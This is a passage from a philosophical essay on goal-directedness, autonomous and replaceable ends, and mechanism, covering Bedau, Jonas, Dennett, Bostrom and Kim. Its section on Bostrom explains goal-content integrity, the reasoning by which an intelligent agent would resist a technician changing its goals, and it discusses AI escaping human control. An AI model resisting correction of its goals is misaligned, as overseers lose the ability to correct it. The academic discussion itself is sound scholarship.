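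Nagel also requires the variables to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. He needed this requirement because, as he admitted, persistence and plasticity alone would apply to "well nigh all processes" in which a system returns to equilibrium. The three definitions handle some standard cases as follows.

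| System and candidate goal | Braithwaite's plasticity | Sommerhoff's directive correlation | Nagel's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, rest at the lowest point | Passes: it comes to rest after many different pushes | Fails: the bob's displacement fixes the restoring force | Fails, for the same reason |
| Ball in a bowl, rest at the bottom | Passes: it can start anywhere on the side | Fails: the slope under the ball fixes the force | Fails, for the same reason |
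| Thermostat, 20 degrees | Passes: it copes with a range of weather | Passes for a band around 20: heating matches heat loss, but either could vary alone | Passes: any heat loss could occur with any furnace output |
| Hunting woodpecker, a grub | Passes: grubs may be in many places | Passes if there is a grub: where the bird pecks matches where the grub is | Passes: a grub in one place is compatible with pecking in another |

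Sommerhoff and Nagel classify systems as most people would want. But a thermostat counts as goal-directed on their accounts only if we imagine it disconnected. Its purpose is to keep furnace output matched to heat loss, so the two do not vary independently while it is working properly.

### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau considers six versions of Nagel's ambiguous requirement and refutes them, usually with a modified pendulum as the counterexample. One version requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes the textbook pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or one that hangs from a balloon, where gravity changes slightly as the balloon rises. Real pendulums usually meet the requirement too, since air resistance and other independent factors affect them. Bedau thinks it obvious that varying a pendulum's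 length does not give it a goal.

If a goal-directed system must have two independent *restoring* forces, as with the kidneys and the muscles, then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it still qualifies, because both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. They aren't coordinated in the relevant sense, because each responds directly to the water in the blood and not to the other.

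Another approach requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes all the pendulums so far, but it also excludes every goal-directed system that works, because in such a system the corrections match the disturbances. Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that spread apart when a steam engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the weights, so the match is produced by the way the parts are connected, not by a law of nature. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing brings the marble back, so that match also depended on how the system was put together.

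The last proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. In Bedau's counterexample, a steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet, and the whole thing hangs from the bob of another pendulum in a chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the chamber. These additions make the causal links complicated and indirect, but the system is still only a pendulum.

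McShea and Babcock's *field theory* avoids the search for independent variables. It holds that a large structure, a field, guides a smaller thing inside it. The sound of a ship surrounds a homing torpedo, so the torpedo can start from anywhere within the sound and get back on course after a deflection. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile steers by the Milky Way, and chemical gradients that span an embryo guide the cells within it. The theory explains how persistence and plasticity are possible, but McShea and Babcock only sketch it in this paper and don't formally defend it. Used as a test for goal-directedness, it would seem to count the marble as goal-directed, since a bowl and the earth's gravity surround the marble and guide it from any starting point. That may not trouble them, because they reject the assumption that teleology is all-or-none and belongs only to living things.

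A field alone also cannot determine the goal. If engineers reversed the connections to a torpedo's rudder, it would turn away from the ship even though the sound was the same. McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms matter too, but in this case the difference between seeking and fleeing is entirely in the mechanism.

The argument over pendulums relies heavily on confident judgments about which systems are goal-directed, and Okasha questions whether those judgments are justified. He argues that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed they knew which processes are goal-directed, apart from a few difficult cases, and tested their analyses against those judgments. This assumes that being goal-directed is an objective property that marks out a natural kind, as being an acid does. One of Okasha's reasons for doubt is that "goal-directed" is neither a technical term in biology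 nor a common one in the general literature. People may instead be projecting goals onto nature, either as a bias that science should drop or as a useful heuristic. If so, there might be no fact about whether the marble is goal-directed.

Bedau considers a related idea, that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if humans take an interest in the state it reaches. He objects that nothing would then have been goal-directed before there were humans, and that undiscovered forms of life would have no goals because nobody takes an interest in the states they reach. He also objects that somebody might care about a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal. These objections are convincing against the claim that our interest *makes* a system goal-directed, but less convincing against the view that no system is literally goal-directed and the description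 is merely useful.

### Whether a goal must be good for something

Bedau argues that the pendulums fail to be goal-directed because their return to rest lacks value, not because they are too simple. On this view, an equilibrium system is not goal-directed when its return to equilibrium has no value for anything. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and people benefit from a steam engine that runs at a steady speed, but a pendulum's return to rest need not benefit anything.

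Bedau takes "X is good for Y" to mean that Y has interests of its own, that these do not depend on how any third party values Y, and that X promotes or partly constitutes them. A plant has an interest in water even though it wants nothing. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but it has no interests, so the water is not good for it. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient. In a note, he relaxes the requirement that value be necessary, because a person might only have believed or intended that the system would be valuable.

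Bedau's main evidence comes from cases where the marble is put to use. In one, a creature has a balance organ made of something like a marble in a bowl, and it keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The marble rolls as it did before, but it now has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use the marble and bowl to test how stable a surface is. Bedau anticipates the objection that the creature adds complexity as well as a beneficiary. He replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets is also complex, yet putting a simple equilibrium system inside it creates no goal.

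A systems theorist's best reply probably starts with Nagel's governor. When an engineer disconnects the governor, the engine can still run, the weights can still spread and there is still steam in the boiler, but the engine's speed no longer controls the steam supply. Shattering the bowl, by contrast, removes the restoring force. So the theorist could require that something in the system registers the system's deviation from the goal and thereby controls a supply of energy that the disturbance did not provide.

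The marble fails this test because it rolls back with energy that the push gave it. The contraption is complex, but it fails too, because nothing in it measures an error. The waterfall powers the magnet, but neither the current nor the traffic on the bridge depends on where the bob is. Thermostats, governors, kidneys and woodpeckers pass. Bedau says in a note that similar conclusions can be drawn about accounts based on internal structure, such as negative feedback, but none of the pendulums he describes has a feedback loop of this kind.

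This test requires looking inside the system, which Nagel wanted to avoid. Mayr had defined goal-directed processes as those guided by an evolved program, and thought that feedback only makes them more precise. Nagel objected that we cannot observe such a program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. A systems theorist who appeals to an error signal can give the same answer, and an error signal in a thermostat is easier to find than a program in a tadpole.

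The balance organ then looks less decisive. It helps the creature only because the creature uses the marble's position to correct its posture, so the case includes both benefit and error correction, while the solar system has neither. To tell which of them matters, we need a case with error correction but no benefit. Suppose a sensor and a motor return a pendulum to its lowest point whenever something moves it, and the parts came together by accident, so nobody benefits from this or ever intended to. Bedau has to say that the device has no goal. The systems theorist can say that it has a useless goal, and that value decides whether it has a *function*. This fits Okasha's point that functions and goals can occur separately, since it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is.

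The maze network of Mini and colleagues raises the question in a real system. Going to the empty corner benefits nobody, and nobody intended it. If a goal must have some real or intended value, the corner cannot be one, however persistently the network heads there. This requirement excludes pendulums, but it seems too strict, especially if we want to be able to say that a machine has acquired a goal nobody wanted. The systems theorist can at least leave open whether the corner is a goal, and settle it by finding out whether anything in the network registers how far it is from the corner.

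The reply has its own difficulties. *The Engineering of Purpose* mentions the fantail, a small wheel that kept eighteenth-century windmills facing the wind. When the mill pointed the wrong way, the wind turned the wheel, which rotated the mill. The wind supplied both the signal and the power, so the fantail may fail the test, although it seems as good a candidate for having a goal as Watt's governor.

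The test also doesn't fully settle which goal a system has. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too low, and somebody sets the dial to 20. The thermostat will persistently keep the room at about 22, whatever the starting temperature. Bedau objects that accounts based on persistence would assign a malfunctioning system the wrong goal, in this case 22. Looking at the error signal can avoid that, because the signal vanishes when the sensor reads 20. But the goal could then be either a room at 20 degrees, which the thermostat misses, or a sensor reading of 20, which it attains. Appealing to benefit favours the room temperature, since nobody gains from the reading itself, but it also favours the occupant's comfort, which the thermostat cannot detect.

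## Ends of one's own and ends that can be replaced

An error signal may show which goal a machine is pursuing without showing whose goal it is. When somebody turns a thermostat down from 20 degrees to 17, the error becomes zero at 17 instead of 20, so by that test the thermostat has a new goal. But the change came from the person, who decided she wanted a different temperature.

Cases like this require a third term, *autonomous*. An end is *substitutable* if an outside party can replace it, and *reinterpretable* if a mechanical description can replace the claim that the system has it. An end is autonomous if it is the system's own, regardless of what an outside party wants from the system or how an observer describes the system.

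These are working definitions, since "autonomous" and "substitutable" are not an established pair of terms in philosophy, but an argument supports each one. Nahas reports that the continental critics of cybernetics, including Hans Jonas, thought a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, which is close to the idea of an autonomous end. Jonas also described a case of substitution, in which a commander replaces a pilot's reasons with orders. The 1943 account of the torpedo supports reinterpretation because it explains each turn by a present error.

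The table applies the definitions to four cases.

| System and end | Autonomous? | Substitutable? | Reinterpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 20 degrees | Apparently not: the occupant wants the warmth | Yes, by turning the dial | Yes: the error and the correction account for what it does |
| Bacterium, more sugar | Disputed: nobody gave it this end, but it may not have ends at all | Not without altering the bacterium | Apparently yes |
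| Soldier under orders, holding a bridge | Only if he has made the commander's end his own | Yes, by a new order | Disputed: nobody has such a description |
| Person with a chosen project, a history of her village | Yes, if any end is | Not normally: others can persuade or obstruct her | Disputed, for the same reason |

The bacterium swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few moments ago, and tumbles less often when the amount is rising. We can predict from this rule that it will drift towards more sugar, without saying that it wants any. But nobody can tell a bacterium to look for something else. A geneticist might be able to change what it responds to, but only by changing part of the bacterium. So an end can be reinterpretable without being substitutable. The end of a torpedo with no radio link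 is another example.

The soldier seems to be the reverse case. His commander can send him to another bridge with one sentence, without changing his training, loyalties or fear of heights. Yet nobody has a mechanical description that would predict how he'll get there if the road is blocked. One could object that such a description must exist because soldiers are made of matter, which would make every end reinterpretable, including the soldier's. But the commander can redirect soldiers without it, and discovering it would not make this easier or harder. So even when we know that somebody can replace an end, we can't infer whether we can describe the behavior without mentioning it.

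Whether an end is autonomous and whether it is substitutable seem to be separate questions. The launched torpedo's end is not substitutable, but it may still belong entirely to the crew. An end that is substitutable may also be a person's own. Imagine a drug that makes the woman in the last row lose interest in her village and want to breed orchids, while her memory, skills and temperament stay the same. Her end was therefore substitutable, but it would be odd to conclude that the history had never really been her project. It seems more accurate to say that whoever gave her the drug took away an end that was hers.

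### Jonas's pilot

Jonas's 1953 critique of cybernetics contains an argument that a homing torpedo has no end of its own. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A man sits in a torpedo and steers it towards a ship.
2. The purpose of hitting the ship is his, and the torpedo around him has none.
3. A mechanism replaces him and does the same steering.
4. Nothing that has a purpose has been added to the torpedo.
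5. So the torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one.

To *serve* a purpose is to be useful for something somebody else is trying to do, as a knife is to a cook, while to *have* a purpose is to be trying to do something oneself. A sheepdog can do both, serving the shepherd while pursuing its own ends, and so can soldiers who themselves want to keep the bridge their commander wants to keep. Jonas therefore needs premise 4 to show that a machine has no purpose, because showing that it serves one is not enough.

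Premise 4 is plausible if it is about the parts. The microphone, the amplifier and the motor that turns the rudder have no purpose. But the conclusion then follows only if a whole made of purposeless parts must itself be purposeless, and wholes often have properties that none of their parts have. You can ride a bicycle to work, for example, but not its chain. The pilot is made of cells, and presumably none of them has the purpose of sinking a ship. If purposeless parts could make only a purposeless whole, the pilot would have no purpose either, and premise 2 would be false.

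We could instead read premise 4 as a claim about the steering mechanism as a whole. The conclusion then follows, but the premise assumes most of what Jonas was trying to prove. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would reject it because they thought the right arrangement of parts is enough for a system to have a purpose. To persuade them, Jonas has to say what the pilot's organisation has that the mechanism's lacks. His answer was that living things have needs, but he has to defend this separately because the torpedo example doesn't establish it.

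The example does support the weaker conclusion that a torpedo's path can't show that a purpose belongs to the torpedo. A torpedo with a pilot and one with a homing mechanism can follow exactly the same path, yet the purpose of the piloted one belongs to its pilot. Rosenblueth and Wiener had drawn the opposite conclusion from their car with and without a driver. Jonas could agree that the two cars move alike and still deny that their movements show whose purpose is involved. I think this is a good objection to any definition of purpose that relies only on behaviour, though it leaves open what we would find if we looked inside the machine.

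In Jonas's example, the pilot may have his own reasons for attacking the ship, but the commander can substitute orders for those reasons, and the pilot will steer the same course. Someone who can obviously have purposes of his own can therefore be serving another person's. Replacing the pilot with a mechanism seems a natural next step, and the torpedo hits the ship in all three cases.

But orders work differently from a homing mechanism. An order gives the pilot a new reason to steer only because he already has ends of his own, such as doing his duty or avoiding a court martial, and he might still refuse. The torpedo has no such ends for the commander to appeal to, so he has to get someone to build it or set it correctly. This favours Jonas's view of the torpedo. It also means that we can't conclude a system has no ends of its own just because somebody can redirect it, since the pilot is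 easy to redirect precisely because he has some.

Jonas's argument is harder to apply to the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. When the network heads for an empty corner, it isn't doing a job that a person used to do, so there is no earlier purpose for it to take over. Claiming that the corner is nobody's end, not even the network's, would require a different argument, because Jonas's starts with a man who has the purpose in question.

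### Dennett's robot

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, argued that if machines can have only borrowed purposes, the same is true of people. He was arguing against philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor, who held that machines have only *derived intentionality*. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a map is. It is derived if it depends on someone else's use or design, as a map's does. The debate is mainly about meaning, but Dennett thought that what a state means depends on what it is for, so his argument applies to ends too.

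His simplest example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Suppose somebody moves it to Panama, where standard machines could not tell the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters. If the new owner chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its job. Accepting a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

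Changing a thermostat's goal requires a physical change to the thermostat, such as turning its dial, but people can change what the drinks machine is for just by moving it and using it differently. An end that people can replace without altering any part of the machine seems to lie in what they do with the machine. Jonas, Searle and Fodor would accept that description. Dennett disagrees with them about whether people's ends are any different.

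He asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century. You would have to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and something would have to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for more than 400 years. You could build a fixed installation in a good location, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you build a giant robot that carries the capsule around, finds energy and moves away from danger. These two strategies roughly correspond to those of plants and animals.

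You will be unconscious the whole time, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may need to compete with their robots for resources or form alliances with them. It will adopt subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. It may also make bad decisions, and another robot could persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

On the view Dennett is attacking, all of the robot's purposes are still derived from yours. But human beings came about in a similar way. Richard Dawkins, the biologist, had described living things as survival machines for their genes. If we are survival machines, then our genes stand to us roughly as the sleeper stands to the robot. The argument can be set out like this:

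1. The robot's ends come from a design process whose point was to preserve the sleeper.
2. Ends that come from such a process are not the system's own.
3. Human ends come from a design process whose point, so to speak, was to preserve genes.
4. So human ends are not our own either.

Most people will want to reject the conclusion, and the obvious way is to give up premise 2. The robot might then have ends of its own too. Dennett prefers to say that human intentionality is derived but still real.

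In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed or ignored this idea as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He blamed a naive anti-Darwinism in the humanities. He may have been right about some of his readers, but one can accept all of the biology and still reject the argument. Our bodies are products of a process that tracked the "interests" of genes (the quotation marks are his), but that doesn't settle whether our ends belong to our genes.

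### What a defender of autonomous ends can answer

The most direct response is that genes don't want anything. The sleeper already wanted to reach 2401 when the robot didn't yet exist, so the robot's end can belong to the sleeper. There is no such person in the human case. Dennett accepts that genes can't reason or foresee anything, and he asks how our literal purposes could depend on merely metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection can respond to reasons without representing them. For example, hearts evolved because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make.

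I find this answer only partly convincing. Without appealing to a designer, it gives a sense in which hearts are *for* circulating blood. But a defender of autonomous ends was worried about ends that belong to another agent, and natural selection is not an agent. Nahas makes a related complaint about understanding organisms as though they were artefacts. He argues that an artefact's function only makes sense in relation to an agent's goals, so we can't use artefacts to explain what it is for an agent to have goals.

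A drawback of relying on this difference is that it makes ownership of ends depend entirely on history. Suppose that a robot exactly like Dennett's came together by accident, with no sleeper or engineer. It would make the same plans and alliances. If the original robot's ends fail to be its own only because they came from somebody, then the accidental robot's ends should be its own. Two machines identical in every part would then differ in whether they have ends of their own.

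A couple might have a child because they want someone to take over the family farm, and bring her up to love farming. Suppose she does love it and takes over the farm. Her end came from her parents' plans about as directly as the robot's came from the sleeper's, but most of us would say that farming is her end as well as theirs. So an end can be one's own even if it came from someone else's purpose. Premise 2 therefore looks false as it stands, even if natural selection has no purposes.

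A defender could therefore judge autonomy by what the system can do now instead of by where its ends came from. People can ignore the interests of their genes, for instance by using contraception, and Dennett agrees that we can devise a highest good of our own. On this view, an end is autonomous if the system can keep it or give it up on grounds that don't come from whoever made the system. The farmer's daughter has an autonomous end if she could have decided to leave. The torpedo doesn't have one, because it has no grounds for anything. The robot might, since it can abandon its mission when another robot persuades it to. This argument would still defend autonomous ends, but it would allow some machines to have them.

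Under this proposal, we have to distinguish abandoning an end from breaking down. A torpedo with a jammed rudder also stops doing what its makers wanted, but it hasn't adopted going round in circles as an end. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to look at whether the new behaviour corrects for disturbances and fits with the rest of what the system does, as the robot's new alliance probably would but the torpedo's circling doesn't.

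Another answer comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that learning makes the difference. As Dennett reports his view, an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it was created, but it could acquire it later. Engineers assign a function to whatever they build into a machine. If the machine then learns from its own encounters with the world, some of its states may come to have functions that nobody assigned. This view is attractive for a trained network, particularly in the case of the corner in the maze.

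Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when the meaning is fixed, and that any such line would be arbitrary. Dennett added that if learning can give a state meaning within a lifetime, natural selection should be able to do so over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske accepted that beliefs and desires explain only learned behaviour. That seems hard to accept, since we would have to deny that any unlearned behaviour is directed at an end of the animal's own. We could avoid this by saying that learning is one way of acquiring such an end and that there may be others.

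### Any goal with any intelligence

Whoever builds Dennett's robot could have given it a different mission. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The name comes from geometry. If we plot intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, almost every point on the graph is a possible agent.

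"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

Bostrom's argument draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything about the value of human life and not be moved by any of it. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

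Bostrom also considers Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that even if it is, the man could still be excellent at planning, and the thesis is about planning.

Other writers have narrowed the claim or warned against stretching it. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that such agents are possible, then overstate the chance of hostile AI.

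There is a similar gap between orthogonality and substitutability. The two claims can be put side by side:

- *Orthogonality:* for almost any level of intelligence and any goal, there could be an agent that has both.
- *Substitutability:* someone can take this particular agent, exchange its goal for another, and leave the rest of it as it was.

Even if a system could have had a different goal, it doesn't follow that its existing goal can be replaced. Length and language are more or less orthogonal in novels, since a 300-page novel could be in Finnish or in Portuguese, but that doesn't mean you can turn a printed Finnish novel into a Portuguese one without changing anything else. Similarly, Mini and colleagues' network could presumably have learned to seek the lower left corner if the cheese had been there in training. To find out whether anyone can redirect the existing network, we need to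 know how it stores its goal, if it stores one at all, and that requires experiments on its internal activity. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect some goals to be hard to replace. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future. So, whatever the goal is, the agent has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from altering it. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. If an agent that wants to count sand understands that a technician is about to make it want something else, it can predict that less sand will get counted. A thermostat can't make this kind of prediction, so its setting is easy to change. For agents that can, greater intelligence might make the goal harder to replace,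 even though orthogonality still holds.

There are exceptions here too, because an agent can have reasons to change its own goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might change its goals to please or annoy others who prefer it to have different ones. It may want to become an agent that is moved by compassion. Or some part of its goal may matter so rarely that it isn't worth storing. In each case the agent makes the change for reasons it already has, unlike when a technician makes the change for it.

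An end can resist change without being autonomous. A navy worried about sabotage could build a torpedo that ignores any signal sent after launch, and this would protect the navy's purpose. Bostrom suggests a fairly undemanding condition for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, which is that they may need to be functionally integrated with the way it makes decisions. A torpedo's reference value would probably meet that condition, but Jonas would say that the torpedo still only serves a purpose. The orthogonality thesis is about what agents would do, so it doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement.

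### Would an intelligent agent revise its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) examine an argument that AI threatens the survival of humanity. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the thesis gets its plausibility from a narrow idea of intelligence.

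Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. When people imagine an AI escaping human control, they imagine *general* intelligence like ours, only more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises if each keeps its own meaning of "intelligence", but the argument is then invalid.

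Müller and Cannon also don't think we can repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose we mean general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, including on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this is a poor way to spend a life. It would be surprising if an intellect far greater than ours couldn't do the same. One could object that such an agent would be unable to reflect on its goals, would never bother to, would reflect without revising them, or would revise them without acting on the revision. Müller and Cannon answer that humans sometimes do all three.

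Suppose instead that we mean instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level, is very good at reaching a given goal but knows nothing about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask how such a system could ever threaten humanity.

The objection bears on autonomy as well as risk. If reflection changes goals in predictable ways, goals and intelligence are not orthogonal. An agent that has examined an end and kept it also has a better claim to call that end its own than an agent that can only pursue what it was given.

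But Bostrom can accept that an intelligent agent could reflect on its goals, because reflecting on a goal doesn't necessarily lead an agent to give it up. When the sand-counting agent asks whether it should care about something else, it needs a standard for judging the alternatives. If it cares only about counting sand, it will judge them by how much sand they lead it to count, and it will keep its goal.

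The human sand-counter has concerns besides counting. He gets lonely and bored, likes music, and minds what his sister thinks of him. When he gives up counting, he is probably relying on some of these concerns. So people's revisions of their goals show that a general intelligence *can* revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence would. We would need to show the latter to refute the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

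Müller and Cannon could reply that grasping an ethical truth is part of being generally intelligent, and that whoever grasps it is moved by it. Bostrom anticipates something like this, arguing that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. Müller and Cannon doubt that such an agent could understand the world well enough to be superintelligent, since the world contains people who reflect on ethics. But an agent can understand a way of thinking without adopting it. A good con man, for example, needs to understand honesty very well to deceive people. AlphaZero's limitation also seems to be that its knowledge covers only board games, so it is little evidence of what a planner with a much wider range could do.

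This reply is strongest when the agent has a single, clearly defined final goal. An agent with conflicting goals would be more like the human sand-counter, and reflecting on them might change which one it acts on. The maze network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which suggests that training need not produce one well-defined goal. As far as anyone knows, the network doesn't reflect on anything. But if a more capable system acquired a similar mixture of goals, we couldn't assume that it would protect them all equally, and it might be hard to predict which it would keep.

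## Whether a complete mechanical explanation removes the end

When we ask which of its goals an agent would keep, we assume that its goals help explain what it does. A sceptic could object that the full calculation through the maze network already gives the probability of every move, so there seems to be nothing left for a goal to explain.

1. Every movement of the system has a sufficient mechanical explanation, in terms of earlier physical states and the laws that connect them to the movement.
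2. If a movement has a sufficient explanation, any second, independent explanation of it is superfluous.
3. An explanation that mentions the system's end would be a second, independent explanation.
4. So the end explains nothing, and mentioning it is only a way of speaking.

If the argument works, every end is reinterpretable. A version of the argument goes back to Richard Taylor's dispute with Rosenblueth and Wiener. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), that dispute was about whether purposive explanations of their examples were superfluous, given that ordinary causes adequately explained the same things. The 1943 paper had avoided the conflict by treating purpose as independent of causality.

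### Malcolm's ladder

The best-known version of the argument is about people. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Malcolm imagines a neurophysiological theory that gives sufficient conditions for every bodily movement not caused by an external force. If you told someone "Get up!" and he got up, the theory would explain his movement by the effect of the sound waves on his ears. *Malcolm's Argument*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, adds that the theory would cover the movements of someone signalling a taxi, playing chess or writing an essay.

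Malcolm's main example is a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat from a roof. We would normally explain the climbing by saying that he wants the hat and believes the ladder will get him to it. The neurophysiological explanation refers to nerve cells and muscle tissue but not to the hat. Malcolm argued that if the neural events were sufficient for the climbing, the man would have made the same movements whether or not he had wanted his hat, so wanting it would not be why he climbed.

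The words "whether or not" are the weak point, because a neural state can be sufficient for a movement while the desire is also necessary for it. A sugar cube's molecular structure is sufficient for it to dissolve in hot tea, but it doesn't follow that the cube would have dissolved even if it hadn't been soluble. Similarly, if the man's desire depends on the state of his brain, without the desire his brain would have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground. Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, replied to Malcolm along these lines in 1969.

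Malcolm thought desires and neural states could not be linked so closely. Part of what "wanting" means is that someone who wants his hat, and thinks he must climb to get it, will climb unless something stops him. Neurophysiological laws are discoveries that could have turned out otherwise, so he denied that they could underlie this connection between wanting and acting. But part of what "poison" means is that poisons make people ill, and chemistry can still explain how arsenic does it. A connection between two concepts seems to leave open what a particular desire or poison consists of.

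Malcolm took the conflict to count against mechanism, the view that such a theory is true of us, rather than against the existence of purposes. Asserting something is a purposive act, so if mechanism removed purposes, nobody could assert that mechanism was true. Malcolm recognised that this would not make mechanism false, since a world could be mechanistic without containing anyone able to say so. But it is awkward to argue that people have no purposes, because arguing is itself purposive.

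### Kim's principle

The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim reopened the question in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), using the same ladder example. He defended a more careful form of premise 2, the *principle of explanatory exclusion*, under which no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. What this principle rules out depends on the meanings of "complete" and "independent", which Kim acknowledged are ambiguous, as McIntyre points out. The man's desire for his hat and the events in his brain could be related in at least five ways.

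- They are the same event under two descriptions. There is then only one cause, and the explanations don't compete.
- Each is only part of the cause, as speed and ice may both contribute to a car crash. Neither explanation is then complete.
- One brings about the other, so they are links in a single causal chain and their explanations aren't independent.
- The desire is distinct from the brain events but depends on them, so its power to move the man depends on theirs.
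- They are separate causes, each sufficient alone, like two bullets that reach a victim's heart at the same moment.

Only the last relation gives the climbing two complete and independent explanations. Kim thought this implausible as an account of ordinary action, because two separate causes would have to coincide whenever anyone acted on purpose. He wrote instead that we must think of the psychological cause's efficacy "as dependent on that of its physical correlate".

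Kim therefore concluded that the same behaviour can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, provided that at least one of them is incomplete or depends on the other. His conclusion is weaker than the sceptic's. If the desire depends on the brain, premise 3 is false, and premise 2 is no reason to discard the explanation that mentions the hat.

*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) describes how Kim at first allowed mental causes that depend on physical ones but later excluded them, arguing that the physical cause is sufficient by itself. It finds no matching change in his view of explanations. On McIntyre's stricter reading, even Kim's papers from the late 1980s allow only one genuine explanation of an event wherever one level depends on another, and require that explanation to be reductive.

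It matters here whether the sceptic is talking about causes or explanations. Liu (2001) separates the worry that mental properties cause nothing from the worry that physical explanations make psychological ones redundant. Fuhrmann and Mendonça, in *Causas excludentes*, defend Kim's exclusion principle and still hold that a mental property can be relevant to explaining a movement without being causally relevant to it. A vase's fragility may be like this. It helps to explain why the vase broke when it fell, although forces between molecules caused the break. Fuhrmann and Mendonça accept that they must then explain how explanatory relevance is grounded in causal relevance. Still, their position shows that someone can accept the exclusion principle and reject the claim that ends explain nothing.

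### People and machines alike

The premises apply to people as well as machines. Malcolm's neurophysiological theory plays the same role for a person as a circuit diagram does for a chess computer. Anyone who uses the argument to deny that machines have real ends, but thinks that people have them, needs to find a relevant difference between the two.

Engineers can give a complete mechanical description of a computer, whereas nobody has one of a brain. This difference in our knowledge doesn't seem to explain why a person would have purposes and a computer would not. If neuroscientists published a complete theory of the brain, it would be odd to say that people had lost their purposes as a result.

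Another reply is that human movements lack sufficient physical causes. That would break the parallel with the computer, but it is a large claim about the nervous system and would need physiological evidence. A third reply is that a person's purposes depend on her brain and therefore don't compete with it. The computer's aim depends on its circuits in much the same way, so if this reply works for one, it works for the other.

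The argument is therefore a poor way to distinguish people from thermostats. There may well be an important difference, but it would have to come from something else, such as the needs that Jonas attributes to living things, or a person's ability to give up an end for reasons of her own.

### Taylor's teleological laws

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, rejected premise 1. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he argued that the laws governing animal and human behaviour might be teleological at the most basic level. A law of this type has the following form, where B is a piece of behaviour and G is a goal:

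If, in the present state of the system and its surroundings, B is required for G, then B occurs.

That climbing is required for getting the hat is a fact about where the hat, the ladder and the man are now, so the law doesn't involve a cause in the future. The law is unusual because it identifies the present situation by what that situation requires for G, rather than by the physical features that such situations share, which a mechanical law would have to specify.

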